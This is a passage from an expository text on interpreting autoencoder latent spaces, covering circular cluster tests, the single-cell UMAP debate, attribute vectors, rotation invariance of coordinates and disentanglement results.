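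To find out what a cluster means, the researcher decodes its centre, looks at real members nearby, and lists the features that differ most from those of the other clusters. The researcher needs the real members because the centre may fall in a gap between items.

Dutagaci, Duan and colleagues (2023) used several of these steps in *Characterization of RNA polymerase II trigger loop mutations*. RNA polymerase II is the enzyme that copies genes into messenger RNA, and its trigger loop is a mobile part that helps to position each new building block. They simulated 135 mutants of the yeast enzyme, measured 62 distances between its parts, and trained a VAE with two latent coordinates on the results. K-means divided the latent vectors into three clusters. The distances decoded from each cluster's centre nearly matched those of the mutant closest to it. In one cluster the loop lay further from the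 incoming building block, and in another it lay further from a neighbouring helix. The raw distances also tended to be longer in harmful mutants, so that pattern was not an artefact of the VAE.

The clusters were less informative about how the mutations affect the enzyme. Dutagaci and colleagues scored the effects on a scale where 1 means increased activity, 0 normal function, −1 reduced activity and −2 death. The cluster averages were close together, at −0.49, −0.75 and −0.83. The mutants nearest the three centres scored 1.02, −2.14 and −1.85, so a mutant with a typical structure for its cluster could have an effect far from the cluster's average. Because the scores came from experiments on yeast and were not used to train this VAE, they are a better test of the clusters' biological importance than the distances used to build the clusters.

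### Class separation when training used the labels

Researchers often colour latent vectors by known class and take visible separation as a sign that the model discovered the classes. This inference is weak if the model was given the labels during training.

Hashimoto, Jude and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, recorded brain activity from a paralysed man as he attempted 30 finger movements. They trained an autoencoder with two latent coordinates to reconstruct the recordings and classify them into 31 conditions (the 30 movements plus rest), with a weight of 0.5 balancing the two goals. In the plot, rest formed its own cluster, and movements of the left and right hands lay on opposite sides.

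The classification loss trains the encoder to move the classes apart, so some separation was to be expected. The labels had also affected the input, because Hashimoto and colleagues kept only the recording channels whose activity differed between conditions. A separate analysis without the autoencoder gives better evidence. It used all the channels and computed the Mahalanobis distance between each pair of conditions, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation from trial to trial. The conditions grouped by hand (left or right) in the right hemisphere and mainly by gesture in the left. The latent plot couldn't show this difference because it pooled both hemispheres.

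Two controls can help when interpreting a plot from an autoencoder trained with class labels. One is to encode trials held out of training. The other is to shuffle the labels, retrain, and plot the result. If the shuffled classes also separate, the network is flexible enough to separate any labelling of its training data, and the original plot is weak evidence that the classes differ. The same caution applies to supervised projections such as linear discriminant analysis, which finds the projection that best separates classes chosen in advance.

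Even when the labels are left out of the VAE's loss, clusters that appear to match them may reflect something else. Abdelrahman, Chew and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid deep learning for mental workload classification using EEG*, trained a VAE on recordings of electrical activity at the scalp from 48 people. They inspected a two-dimensional projection by eye and found clusters for four levels of mental workload. But each person had only one recording at rest and one during a task, and a single rating determined whether the task recording counted as low, medium or high workload. All segments of that recording therefore have the same colour in the plot, so the plot would show patches of one colour even if the VAE had grouped the segments by person.

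Abdelrahman and colleagues' accuracy figure avoids this problem because they tested their classifier on each person after training it on the others. The 83.9% accuracy is evidence that the recordings contain information about workload, but a classifier can use such information whether or not the latent vectors form clusters.

### Yeast cells sorted with and without labels

Clusters in a latent space can match known categories only partly. In *Self-Learning Microfluidic Platform for Single-Cell Imaging and Classification in Flow*, Constantinou, Jendrusch and colleagues (2019) photographed yeast cells flowing past a microscope and trained a VAE with ten latent coordinates on the images, without species labels. They then ran k-means on the ten-dimensional vectors and used t-SNE only to plot them. The two clusters matched the two species, one mostly round and the other rod-shaped, for 74% of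 the cells. With two equally common species, an arbitrary split would match about half.

They next trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a boundary between classes, on the same latent vectors, using ten labelled images per species. It was right 88% of the time, so the vectors contained more information about species than k-means had recovered. K-means groups cells by overall distance, and cells close together in this latent space were similar in focus and shape as well as species. Its errors included small, blurred cells of the round species and blurred, rounded cells of the rod-shaped one, which even experts find hard to tell apart.

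Much better image models exist now, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the comparison is still useful. When a known class doesn't form a cluster, a classifier trained on a few labelled latent vectors and tested on others can show whether information about the class is missing or spread along directions that contribute little to distance.

### Circular tests

A researcher who finds two clusters may want to test whether they differ. The usual tests assume that the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the data, and they fail badly when the groups were defined using the same data.

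Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, splits them at the median, and compares the halves. The upper half averages about 0.80 and the lower half about −0.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.60 within each. The t statistic, which divides the difference in means by its standard error, is then

$$t = \frac{0.80 - (-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{50} + \tfrac{1}{50}}} \approx 13$$

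There is only one group here, and the difference arises because the split put the large numbers on one side. The t value still looks like overwhelming evidence for two groups, since the usual threshold for significance is about 2. More data makes the problem worse because t grows with the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 draws, it would be about 130.

*Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) illustrates this error, known as double dipping, with two clusters that an algorithm imposes on a single Gaussian distribution. The error also affects features not used for the split. In the example, a second feature correlated at 0.5 with the first would differ between the halves with a t of about 4. An encoder computes each latent coordinate from the whole item, so nearly every feature it has captured will differ between clusters to some extent.

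Cluster quality scores can also suggest groups that don't exist. Splitting a single normal distribution at its mean gives a silhouette score of about 0.55, which someone could easily mistake for moderate evidence of two groups. A simple control is to generate artificial vectors from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the latent vectors, cluster them in the same way, and score the result. If the real vectors score no higher, the clusters need other evidence to support them.

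A simple data split doesn't solve the problem. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) illustrates this with a procedure that clusters one part of the data, assigns the rest to those clusters with a nearest-neighbour rule, and tests for a difference among the newly assigned items. In the earlier example, this amounts to dividing 100 fresh draws at the old median. The t statistic would again be about 13, because the values being tested still determine which group each draw joins.

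Held-out data can test a cluster if the researcher uses something that played no part in assigning items to clusters, such as a later measurement or a label that the model never received. They can also show whether a cluster recurs. The researcher splits the data in half, trains a model and finds clusters separately on each half, then checks whether both sets of clusters divide a common set of items in the same way. A single elongated cloud could still pass this check as two clusters, because the clustering splits it across the middle in both halves.

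Selective inference changes the test itself. It asks how large a difference one should expect among data sets that the algorithm would have divided in the same way:

$$p = P(D \geq d \mid \text{the algorithm returns clusters } A \text{ and } B)$$

Here d is the observed difference between the cluster means, and D is the difference that would arise if the true means were equal. In the normal example, a difference of 1.6 is typical given the split, so the p-value is not small. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) provides an exact test of this type for hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by successive merging. The test uses all the data but assumes that the noise variance is known. The k-means paper develops a corresponding test for k-means, and *Post-clustering difference testing* addresses whether a single feature separates two clusters.

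In a latent space, these tests correct for the clustering step but not for the encoder's training, which usually used the same items. A significant result also doesn't establish distinct types. If the true values of the items were spread evenly along a line, the two ends would have different means and could pass the test with no gap between them.

### The dispute over single-cell plots

The longest debate about how far to trust plotted clusters has been in single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes the standard procedure, in which researchers reduce the measurements to fewer dimensions with PCA, link each cell to its nearest neighbours in a graph, and use that graph both to find clusters and to draw a UMAP plot.

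Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that such plots do more harm than good in exploring data. One objection is that the clustering and the plot come from the same graph of neighbours, so an error in the graph would appear in both. Researchers nevertheless often take compact clusters on the plot as confirmation of the clustering.

The plots also changed which cells were close together. Between a cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot and its 30 nearest in the gene data, the average Jaccard distance (the share of the combined neighbours that are not in both lists) was above 0.7. That corresponds to fewer than about 14 neighbours in common. The plots also poorly preserved the order of cell types by distance from one another, with correlations of 0.4 or less.

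Some of the errors could reverse a conclusion. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells with two methods. Both mixed the cells about equally well in the full gene data, but in the UMAP plots one method seemed to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all. In a standard set of handwritten digits, they also found wrong digits inside clusters that seemed to hold only one digit. The software may have hidden them by drawing other points on top.

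For their best-known argument, Chari and Pachter built an autoencoder called Picasso that arranges cells in any chosen outline while trying to preserve the distances between them. They measured how well an elephant-shaped plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. It did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, so they concluded that the shapes in ordinary plots are arbitrary too.

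Lause, Berens and Kobak reproduced these scores in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* (2024) but rejected the conclusion. They checked instead how often a cell's neighbours on the plot were of the same type, because both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. The figure was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on all three data sets, and below 62% for the elephant and for PCA. t-SNE and UMAP kept only 15% to 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours, but the elephant and PCA kept less than 5%. Other cells of the same type had evidently replaced most of the neighbours that t-SNE and UMAP lost.

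This answers the elephant argument, I think it is fair to say, for anyone who wants to see cell types.

 The elephant mixes the types together, while t-SNE and UMAP keep them apart.

A harder problem is that the type labels in the three data sets came from clustering, so a plot might match them because both rely on similar neighbours. Lause and colleagues recognised this and repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types, with the same outcome. But the simulation contained distinct types by design, so it shows that the methods can display real groups, but not how often they display false ones.

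The two sides also report different results on whether the plot loses information about cell type. Chari and Pachter predicted each cell's label from its 50 nearest neighbours, and their predictions were consistently less accurate on the plot than in higher dimensions. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and mostly different data, and found that predictions from t-SNE and UMAP were at least as accurate as those from the full gene data. Small groups could explain part of the difference, since a cell whose type has only 20 members will have mostly cells of other types among its 50 nearest neighbours.

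Silhouette scores were much higher on the plots than in the gene data. Lause and colleagues suggest that distances across thousands of genes are too noisy to be worth preserving. But Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE can draw the same well-separated clusters from data with almost no separation, so the plots may instead be exaggerating the separation. A high score on the plot is consistent with both explanations.

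The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that the plots distort distances and advise against using plotted positions for further calculations. They disagree about whether to use the plots for exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend using them to find hypotheses to check in the full data, while Chari and Pachter would go straight to displays built for one question, such as a heatmap of the genes that define each cluster.

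Later work partly supports both sides. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) reports that t-SNE and UMAP tend to separate existing clusters rather well, but proposes finding the clusters first and plotting them afterwards. *EmbedOR* found that both methods, especially UMAP, broke up a continuous path of development in human forebrain cells. Other researchers have built tools to locate such distortions. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents one, and *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes another, which marks where a plot separates neighbours or puts distant points together. On current evidence, it is reasonable to treat a plotted cluster as a hypothesis, but not as a final result.

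### How four fields use projections

Many published papers treat the plot as a result. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, studied how projections are used outside computer science. They first counted citations of 78 papers that introduced projection methods, and found 21,249 citing papers in 20 subject areas. The most cited methods were t-SNE, PCA and UMAP.

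For a closer reading, they searched a literature database for recent papers in biology, chemistry, physics and business. Of the 52,141 results, 21,083 had more than five citations. They sampled 500 from each field, obtained the full text of 930, and kept the 347 that contained a plot of projected data. They then picked papers from these at random, removed some that the database had misclassified, and read the remaining 71. They recorded the tasks each paper used its plot for, so one paper could count under several.

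| Task | Papers (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Compare or define several clusters | 46 |
| Give meaning to axes or regions | 34 |
| Relate positions to another variable | 29 |
| Describe a single cluster | 23 |
| Describe a single point | 9 |
| Compare several points | 8 |
| Describe outliers | 5 |

Comparing clusters was the most common task, at 65%, although with a sample of 71 the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. t-SNE and UMAP are risky for this task because it often involves interpreting the distances between groups.

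In the most common workflow, researchers plotted samples whose classes they already knew, such as honeys from different flowers, to confirm that their measurements could tell the classes apart. They took visible separation as proof. Cashman and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on the full data may suit this purpose better, because a projection discards information.

Cashman and colleagues also found papers that interpreted distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve those distances, and papers that ran t-tests on PCA output, which they describe as double dipping. One paper encoded images of mouse brain activity with a VAE and compared how widely the points spread under different conditions, but equal distances in the latent space don't necessarily correspond to equal changes in the images. Cashman and colleagues call incorrect testing rampant but don't count these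 errors, so their review doesn't show how common the errors are.

### A continuum instead of types

Latent vectors are sometimes best described as having no clusters. David (2025), in *Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users*, trained VAEs on data from 2,058 people. Each person was represented by 384 numbers that summarised more than a thousand short texts, mostly survey responses. PCA plots of the latent vectors showed a continuous spread with only weak grouping. A hierarchical VAE fitted the data better and gave a similar result. David concludes that people in this data set differ by degree along a few dimensions and do not fall into types.

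The conclusion is plausible, but the plots give it limited support. The KL term favours a smooth spread even if users fall into distinct types, and two principal components can miss groups that separate along other directions. Clustering the original 384 numbers would be a useful check. Another would be to add artificial users of two clearly different types and see whether the same procedure reveals them. If it didn't, the smooth plot of real users would not be evidence against types.

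David then interpreted one prominent latent coordinate by comparing users at its two ends. Users with high values gave extreme answers, such as "strongly agree", about 63 more times than users with low values, and neutral answers about 73 fewer times, so David reads the coordinate as strength of opinion. This description fits the answers well, but the reported p-value below 0.001 adds little support because the encoder computed the coordinate from a summary of those same answers.

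The effect size needs similar care. David reports a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by convention, but comparing extremes inflates the difference. If the groups were the top and bottom tenths of a normally distributed coordinate, a correlation of only about 0.23 between the coordinate and the answers would produce a difference of 0.8. The correlation across all users, preferably users not used to train the model, would better show how well the coordinate predicts a typical person's answers.

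## Giving meaning to directions in the latent space

Researchers name directions as well as clusters, as David did when interpreting one latent coordinate as strength of opinion. Calling a direction "smiling" means that a step along it from any starting point should make the decoded face smile more and change nothing else. Researchers often base such a name on a handful of decoded examples, and the next example may contradict it.

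### Traversals, interpolation and attribute vectors

The traversals of the blurred spot can be written as a formula. If g is the decoder, z the starting vector and e_k the vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, a traversal of coordinate k consists of the outputs

$$x(t) = g(z + t\,e_k)$$

for a series of values of t. The method suits any data that a person can inspect once decoded, including the heartbeats in the next section. Its result depends on the starting point and the range. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, found that traversals centred on each item's own latent mean were better at revealing which coordinates carry information. A single fixed range can miss the region where the encoder places an item.

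Interpolation moves in a straight line from one item's latent vector to another's:

$$x(t) = g((1-t)\,z_A + t\,z_B), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

A smooth sequence is weak evidence about the data, because a neural decoder is normally a continuous function and, as with the digit sheet, produces an output for every position. Many researchers nevertheless take smoothness as a sign that the model has learned meaningful structure, and an abrupt jump as a sign that it has memorised examples.

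The middle of the line may also lie where the model has had little training. Two random draws from a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian each have a length of about 22.6, but their midpoint has a length of about 16, and a draw that short practically never occurs. A curved path can avoid such regions, though its images may not differ much from those along the straight line. Syrota and colleagues decoded one geodesic and the straight line between the same two points in a VAE trained on celebrity faces, and saw no significant difference between the images.

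An attribute vector is the difference between the average latent vectors of two groups, A and B. Adding a multiple of it to some other item's vector should give that item more of whatever separates the groups:

$$v = \bar{z}_A - \bar{z}_B, \qquad x' = g(z + \alpha v)$$

The best-known example comes from word embeddings, where king − man + woman gives a vector close to that of queen. The standard test of such analogies counts an answer as correct if the expected word is the nearest neighbour of the result, excluding the words in the question. Liu and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a vector that should turn verbs into participles. "Dancing" is already the nearest neighbour of "dance", so the analogy passes even though the vector does almost nothing. "Slowing" is not among the nearest neighbours of "slow" until the vector is added, but other words are still closer, so the analogy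 fails. Comparing the neighbours before and after the addition reveals both errors.

### Measuring how consistent an attribute vector is

Any two groups have an average difference, even if the differences between individual members point in all directions. Liu and colleagues therefore test whether the individual differences agree. They take pairs with one item from each group, compute the difference vector u of each pair, and measure the cosine similarity of these vectors:

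$$\cos(u_i, u_j) = \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

The value is 1 if two differences point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They then do the same for pairs of random items and express the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{m_{\text{attribute}} - m_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

If the attribute pairs had an average cosine of 0.30, the random pairs averaged 0, and the pooled standard deviation were 0.15, d would be 2. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because average cosines shrink as dimensions are added, so raw values from an 8-dimensional and a 32-dimensional space are not comparable. For the participle vector, the alignment was weaker in a 50-dimensional word embedding than in larger ones. Analogy scores were also lower in 50 dimensions (52.8%) than in 100 (78.0%) or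 300 (78.7%).

A high d can be circular, like a test between clusters, if someone picked the groups from the latent space. Suppose the latent vectors are draws from a 32-dimensional standard Gaussian, which has no structure, and someone compares the top and bottom tenths of items along an arbitrary direction. The pairs would have an average cosine of about 0.16, and d would be about 1, which is large by convention. The system built by Liu and colleagues carries this risk because it lets users define groups by selecting patches of a plot.

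### The emoji "gender" direction

Students from a visualisation class used the system on VAEs trained on emoji images. One student defined an attribute vector from male to female faces in a 32-dimensional latent space. Moving the average male face along this vector turned it into a female one, and the student guessed that the model encoded gender as hair length.

The vector worked on several other emojis. It lengthened the hair of a male health worker, a pilot and a man in a turban, leaving the turban unchanged. But the plain "man" emoji stayed practically the same, and a full-length dancing man did not turn into a woman. The student concluded that the direction added dark pixels at particular places in the image, rather than representing gender or hair length. In a head-and-shoulders emoji, those places are presumably where long hair would fall.

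This explanation fits both the successes and the failures, but it rests on a few examples. It could be tested directly by shifting a face a few pixels, encoding it again and applying the vector. If the vector adds pixels at fixed places, the dark patch will stay where it was while the face moves. The alignment test could not have revealed this problem, because adding the same dark pixels every time is a consistent change.

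Another student studied the thick black outline that Microsoft draws around its emojis and Twitter does not. The student defined the outline vector on smileys and applied it to a cookie. With 32 latent coordinates, the cookie gained an outline and kept its other properties. With 16 it also changed colour, with 8 the outline became confused with the surrounding shadows, and with 4 the cookie turned into a rectangle. The average smiley still gained its outline reasonably well in all of these spaces, so a figure showing only the averaged sequence would not have revealed these problems.

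### Checking GAN directions in 2022

Jeong, Liu and Berger (2022), in *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, built an early tool for checking one direction from many starting points in StyleGAN. For a direction a of length 1, they first removed whatever amount of it the starting vector already contained, then moved along it in equal steps:

$$\tilde{z} = (I - aa^\top)z, \qquad z(t) = \tilde{z} + t\,a$$

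Trained classifiers scored each generated face for attributes such as smiling, beards and glasses. The tool fitted a straight line to each attribute's scores along each walk and plotted the line's slope against its R², the share of the variation the line explains. A good "smiling" direction should give steep slopes with high R² for smiling and attributes that go with it, such as raised cheekbones, and flat slopes for everything else.

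A direction found with labelled examples of smiling came close to changing only the smile, although some walks along it also added glasses. The "no beard" direction changed many more attributes. The "young" direction often turned men into women and removed glasses, and Jeong and colleagues suspected that the training photographs contained more older men than older women.

If the two groups used to compute an attribute vector differ in another attribute, the vector includes that difference too. For example, if 70% of the young group and 40% of the old group are women, subtracting the old group's average from the young group's gives the age difference plus 0.3 times the difference between women and men, assuming that the two effects add. Choosing groups with equal shares of women removes the gender term.

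The tool can detect only attributes for which someone has trained a classifier, and the classifiers' mistakes affect its results. For instance, if a classifier relies partly on glasses to estimate age, the tool will show a change in age when only the glasses have disappeared. Jeong and colleagues therefore let users open the images behind any walk.

### Ovarian cancer and the largest coordinate

Scientists who name a direction may want to know which measurements change along it. Way and Greene trained a VAE on the activity of 5,000 genes in cancer patients. To find the genes that differ most between subtypes of high-grade serous ovarian cancer, they subtracted one subtype's average latent vector from another's. They then took the coordinate with the largest difference and examined the decoder's weights for it.

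Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the whole attribute vector. They compared differentiated with proliferative tumours, and mesenchymal with immunoreactive ones, and selected genes that lay more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. The resulting lists shared few genes with the earlier ones, and in several cases none. They also pointed to different biological pathways.

Nobody confirmed this biological result. Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to do so and sent their analysis to Way and Greene, who agreed that the approach was correct. Their agreement supports the method, but finding out which genes matter would require data from other patients or laboratory experiments.

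They also plotted the patients along the attribute vector and found that the two subtypes were well separated. This evidence is circular too, because the same patients were used to compute the vector. Even two random groups of 50 drawn from the same 100-dimensional standard Gaussian would have means about two standard deviations apart along a vector computed this way. A fair test would use patients who were left out of the averages.

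### Why the largest coordinate can change

The objection to reading one coordinate is that a model's latent space can be rotated without changing anything it generates. Suppose the attribute vector between two subtypes is (3, 4), so that the second coordinate looks more important. Now rotate the space:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

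If the new decoder reverses the rotation before decoding, every item gives the same output as before. The rotation doesn't change a standard Gaussian prior either. The attribute vector still has length 5, but the first coordinate now accounts for all of it, so which coordinate is "most important" depends on the choice of axes.

Using only the largest coordinate can also bring in irrelevant genes. In the original space, this replaces (3, 4) with (0, 4), which the rotation turns into (3.2, 2.4). The 3.2 lies along the difference between the subtypes, but the 2.4 is a change at right angles to it. The complete attribute vector avoids this because adding it and decoding gives the same output in both versions of the space.

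### How the encoder's noise fixes the axes

The rotation argument doesn't fully apply to VAEs as people usually build them. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) proves that rotation leaves the VAE objective unchanged as long as the encoder's distributions can rotate too. The usual encoder's distributions can't, because it outputs one σ per coordinate and no correlations (a "diagonal posterior"). Its noise can be wider along one axis than another but cannot be tilted.

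Suppose the noise for an item has σ = 0.1 in one coordinate and 0.5 in the other. After the rotation above, the noise in the two coordinates would have a correlation of about 0.92, which a diagonal encoder cannot produce. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, replacing it with even the best uncorrelated noise would make the objective about 0.9 nats worse per item, so training favours the original axes. If both coordinates had the same σ, the noise would be equal in every direction, so rotation would not change the objective and the axes would remain arbitrary.

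*Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) demonstrates the effect in factor analysis, a linear relative of the VAE. Rotating the model's weights does not change how well it fits the data, but an objective with uncorrelated noise favours the PCA directions. For nonlinear decoders, Rolínek and colleagues show that the noise pushes the columns of the Jacobian towards being orthogonal, so small steps along different coordinates change the output in different ways.

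Experiments support this account. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, replaced the diagonal posterior of a β-VAE with a more flexible distribution, without changing the architecture or training procedure. They scored how well single coordinates matched the known factors behind the images. Averaged over ten runs, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of artificial scenes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, a set of simple white shapes. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports a similar contrast on dSprites. As β rose, coordinates lined up with the true factors in VAEs with a diagonal posterior, but not in those whose posterior allowed correlations.

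So the coordinates that Way and Greene examined were probably not wholly arbitrary, but the mechanism does not make an axis line up with the difference between two cancer subtypes. An attribute vector can still have large entries in several coordinates, in which case examining only one of them misses part of the vector.

### Disentanglement and the impossibility theorem

In a disentangled model, each coordinate varies one factor of the data and no other, so each can be read alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee disentanglement for arbitrary data without labels.

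Their theorem shows that for any prior with two or more independent coordinates, there are infinitely many invertible maps f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. For a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, a rotation by 45 degrees is one such map. For points spread evenly over a square, one can convert each coordinate to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. A representation that is disentangled with respect to z is entangled with respect to f(z), but a model built on z and a model built on f(z) can generate exactly the same data, so no amount of data can show which one is right.

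The theorem still allows disentanglement to succeed in some cases. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for any structure in real data, and that a given model may naturally reach the right solution. Success then depends on assumptions built into the model that happen to be true of the data, such as the bias towards right angles that a diagonal posterior creates.

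Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to see how often current methods succeeded. On each of seven image sets, they trained six VAE variants with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. They measured disentanglement in six ways.

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE | How accurately a linear classifier identifies which factor was held fixed |
| FactorVAE | The same task, with a majority vote in place of the linear classifier |
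| Mutual Information Gap (MIG) | For each factor, the gap between the two coordinates that carry most information about it |
| SAP | For each factor, the gap in prediction error between the two most predictive coordinates |
| Modularity | Whether each coordinate depends on at most one factor |
| DCI Disentanglement | Whether each coordinate is important for predicting only one factor |

For example, MIG takes the gap between the information that the two best coordinates carry about a factor and divides it by the factor's entropy. If a factor has an entropy of 2 bits, and the two best coordinates carry 1.5 and 0.5 bits about it, the score for that factor is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. All six measures need the true factors, which are seldom known except for artificial images. Tests with human users, described later, take another approach. The measures broadly agreed with each other, except for Modularity.

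The choice of VAE variant explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Variant and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, so a run with poor settings could outscore one with good settings if its seed was better. The researchers could not identify the good runs without labels because reconstruction error, the KL term and other unsupervised scores showed no clear relation to disentanglement.

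Reusing settings from another data set helped little. Settings that scored best on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when tried with a new seed on the same data and measure. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure also changed. These models are old VAEs trained on toy-like images, but the results still matter for anyone naming a coordinate, because a clean traversal from one trained model may not reappear in the next.

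In the same study, stronger regularisation generally made the coordinates of random draws less correlated, as intended, but made the coordinates of the means more correlated. Researchers normally plot the means, so they should not assume that the plot's axes are independent just because the training objective encouraged independence.

Simon and colleagues respond to the theorem by adding assumptions under which the factors can be recovered. They assume that different factors change the output in directions at right angles to each other (together with a technical condition on how those directions turn), and that every combination of factor values is possible, even if some are rare. They prove that these assumptions determine the factors up to their order and the scale on which each is measured.

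Their example is the position of a ball on a rectangular field. Horizontal and vertical position change the picture in perpendicular ways, and so do distance and angle from a corner. Only the first pair meets the requirement that all combinations of values be possible, because every horizontal position can occur with every vertical one, whereas the largest distance from the corner occurs at only one angle.

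In tests with 720 models on artificial data, a penalty that enforced right angles greatly improved recovery of the factors, even when the factors were correlated. The data were designed to satisfy the assumptions, but real data may not. Karras and colleagues give the example of a training set without long-haired men, in which one combination of factors is missing. The proof does not contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which concerns arbitrary data. The question is now whether a particular data set meets the assumptions, which plots of the latent space can't show.

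### Distances and angles instead of coordinates

Syrota and colleagues look for quantities that stay the same whichever coordinates the model uses, rather than trying to identify the coordinates themselves. Geodesic distances, angles and volumes have this property under the conditions given earlier, provided they are all measured through the decoder.

This matters for attribute vectors because researchers often compare their directions. The system built by Liu and colleagues displays the cosine similarity of attribute vectors and treats those at right angles as independent. But the ordinary cosine depends on how the latent space is stretched. Measured through the decoder, the cosine between directions u and w is

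$$\cos\theta = \frac{u^\top J^\top J\,w}{\sqrt{u^\top J^\top J\,u}\,\sqrt{w^\top J^\top J\,w}}$$

The toy decoder from earlier multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and keeps the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles in the latent space, but they change the output by (10, 1) and (10, −1), which are only about 11 degrees apart. Two attributes that look independent in the latent space can therefore have almost the same effect on the output.

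Identifying the angle between two directions does not show what either direction means. Syrota and colleagues note that their approach leaves the latent space without preferred axes, which makes it hard to split into separate factors. They suggest looking for geometric factors, such as principal geodesics, a curved counterpart of principal components, but don't test the idea.

### Heatmaps aligned across training runs

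For data such as medical records or wine measurements, a traversal produces rows of numbers that are hard to judge by eye. Lang and colleagues summarise traversals in a heatmap with one row per latent coordinate and one column per feature. They move coordinate k through L steps for each item, decode every step, and calculate how much each feature j varies. The average over n items fills one cell:

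$$s_{jk}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}_{l}\left[g_j(z_i + t_l\,e_k)\right]$$

For small steps, the variance for one item is roughly the squared derivative of feature j with respect to coordinate k, times the variance of the steps. A dark cell therefore means the decoder's output for that feature is sensitive to the coordinate. The cell doesn't show whether the feature rises or falls.

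A single run can be misleading, so they train the model several times, usually ten. The coordinates come out in a different order each time, so averaging the heatmaps directly would mix unrelated rows. Their alignment method uses the KL term to separate informative coordinates from the rest, and takes the run with the most informative coordinates as the reference. It then repeatedly matches the two most strongly correlated rows until no correlation exceeds a threshold, and finally averages the heatmaps.

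They also introduce bfVAE, a model that combines earlier variants by minimising

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \beta\,|D_{KL} - C| + \gamma\,D_{KL}\left(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\right)$$

The constant C sets how much information the latent vector should carry, and the last term penalises dependence between coordinates. bfVAE recovered the correct number of factors on two artificial data sets, one with four and one with six, and the heatmaps closely matched the true links between factors and features. On white wine data, one coordinate mainly changed fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, so "acidity" is a reasonable name for it. Another coordinate changed density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide, and it has no equally obvious name.

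To compare models without relying on known factors, Lang and colleagues score each heatmap from 0 to 1. The score is high if different coordinates affect different features, most features respond to some coordinate, and no coordinate dominates. bfVAE scored 0.89 and 0.91 on the artificial data, but only 0.08 to 0.18 on gene activity, football statistics, celebrity faces and handwritten digits. It had the highest score in most comparisons.

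A low score does not necessarily mean that a model is entangled. One gene can take part in several biological processes, so even perfectly separated processes would affect overlapping sets of genes. Lang and colleagues make this point and call the score a non-causal proxy. On the artificial data, the score rises and falls with two established measures less consistently than they report. On the smaller artificial set, a variant called DIP-VAE-I scored higher than the standard VAE (0.63 against 0.54) but lower on the BetaVAE measure (0.84 against 0.96).

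Alignment corrects for reordered coordinates but not for rotated ones. For example, if two features are each controlled by their own coordinate, the rows of the heatmap are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If another run rotates the space by 45 degrees, both rows become (0.5, 0.5), and no reordering makes them match the originals. The separation score then falls from 1 to 0, although the two models generate identical data. The method also pairs leftover coordinates at random before averaging, so the individual runs are worth inspecting alongside the average.

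In images, each pixel is a feature, and the heatmap shows where a coordinate has an effect. For celebrity faces, Lang and colleagues combined these maps with traversals to label coordinates as hair, skin tone and the horizontal angle of the head. The map alone would not be enough, because a bright region around the head could mean longer hair, darker hair or, as with the emojis, dark pixels at fixed places.

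### Local principal components

A direction that works in one part of a latent space may fail in another, as the outline vector did when the student moved from smileys to a cookie. This is the reason for the neighbourhoods in LatentGandr, the tool by Li and colleagues described earlier. A point in neighbourhood i has the form

$$z = m_i + a_1 u_{i1} + a_2 u_{i2} + \dots$$

where m_i is the neighbourhood's average, the vectors u are its principal components, and the user sets the amounts a.

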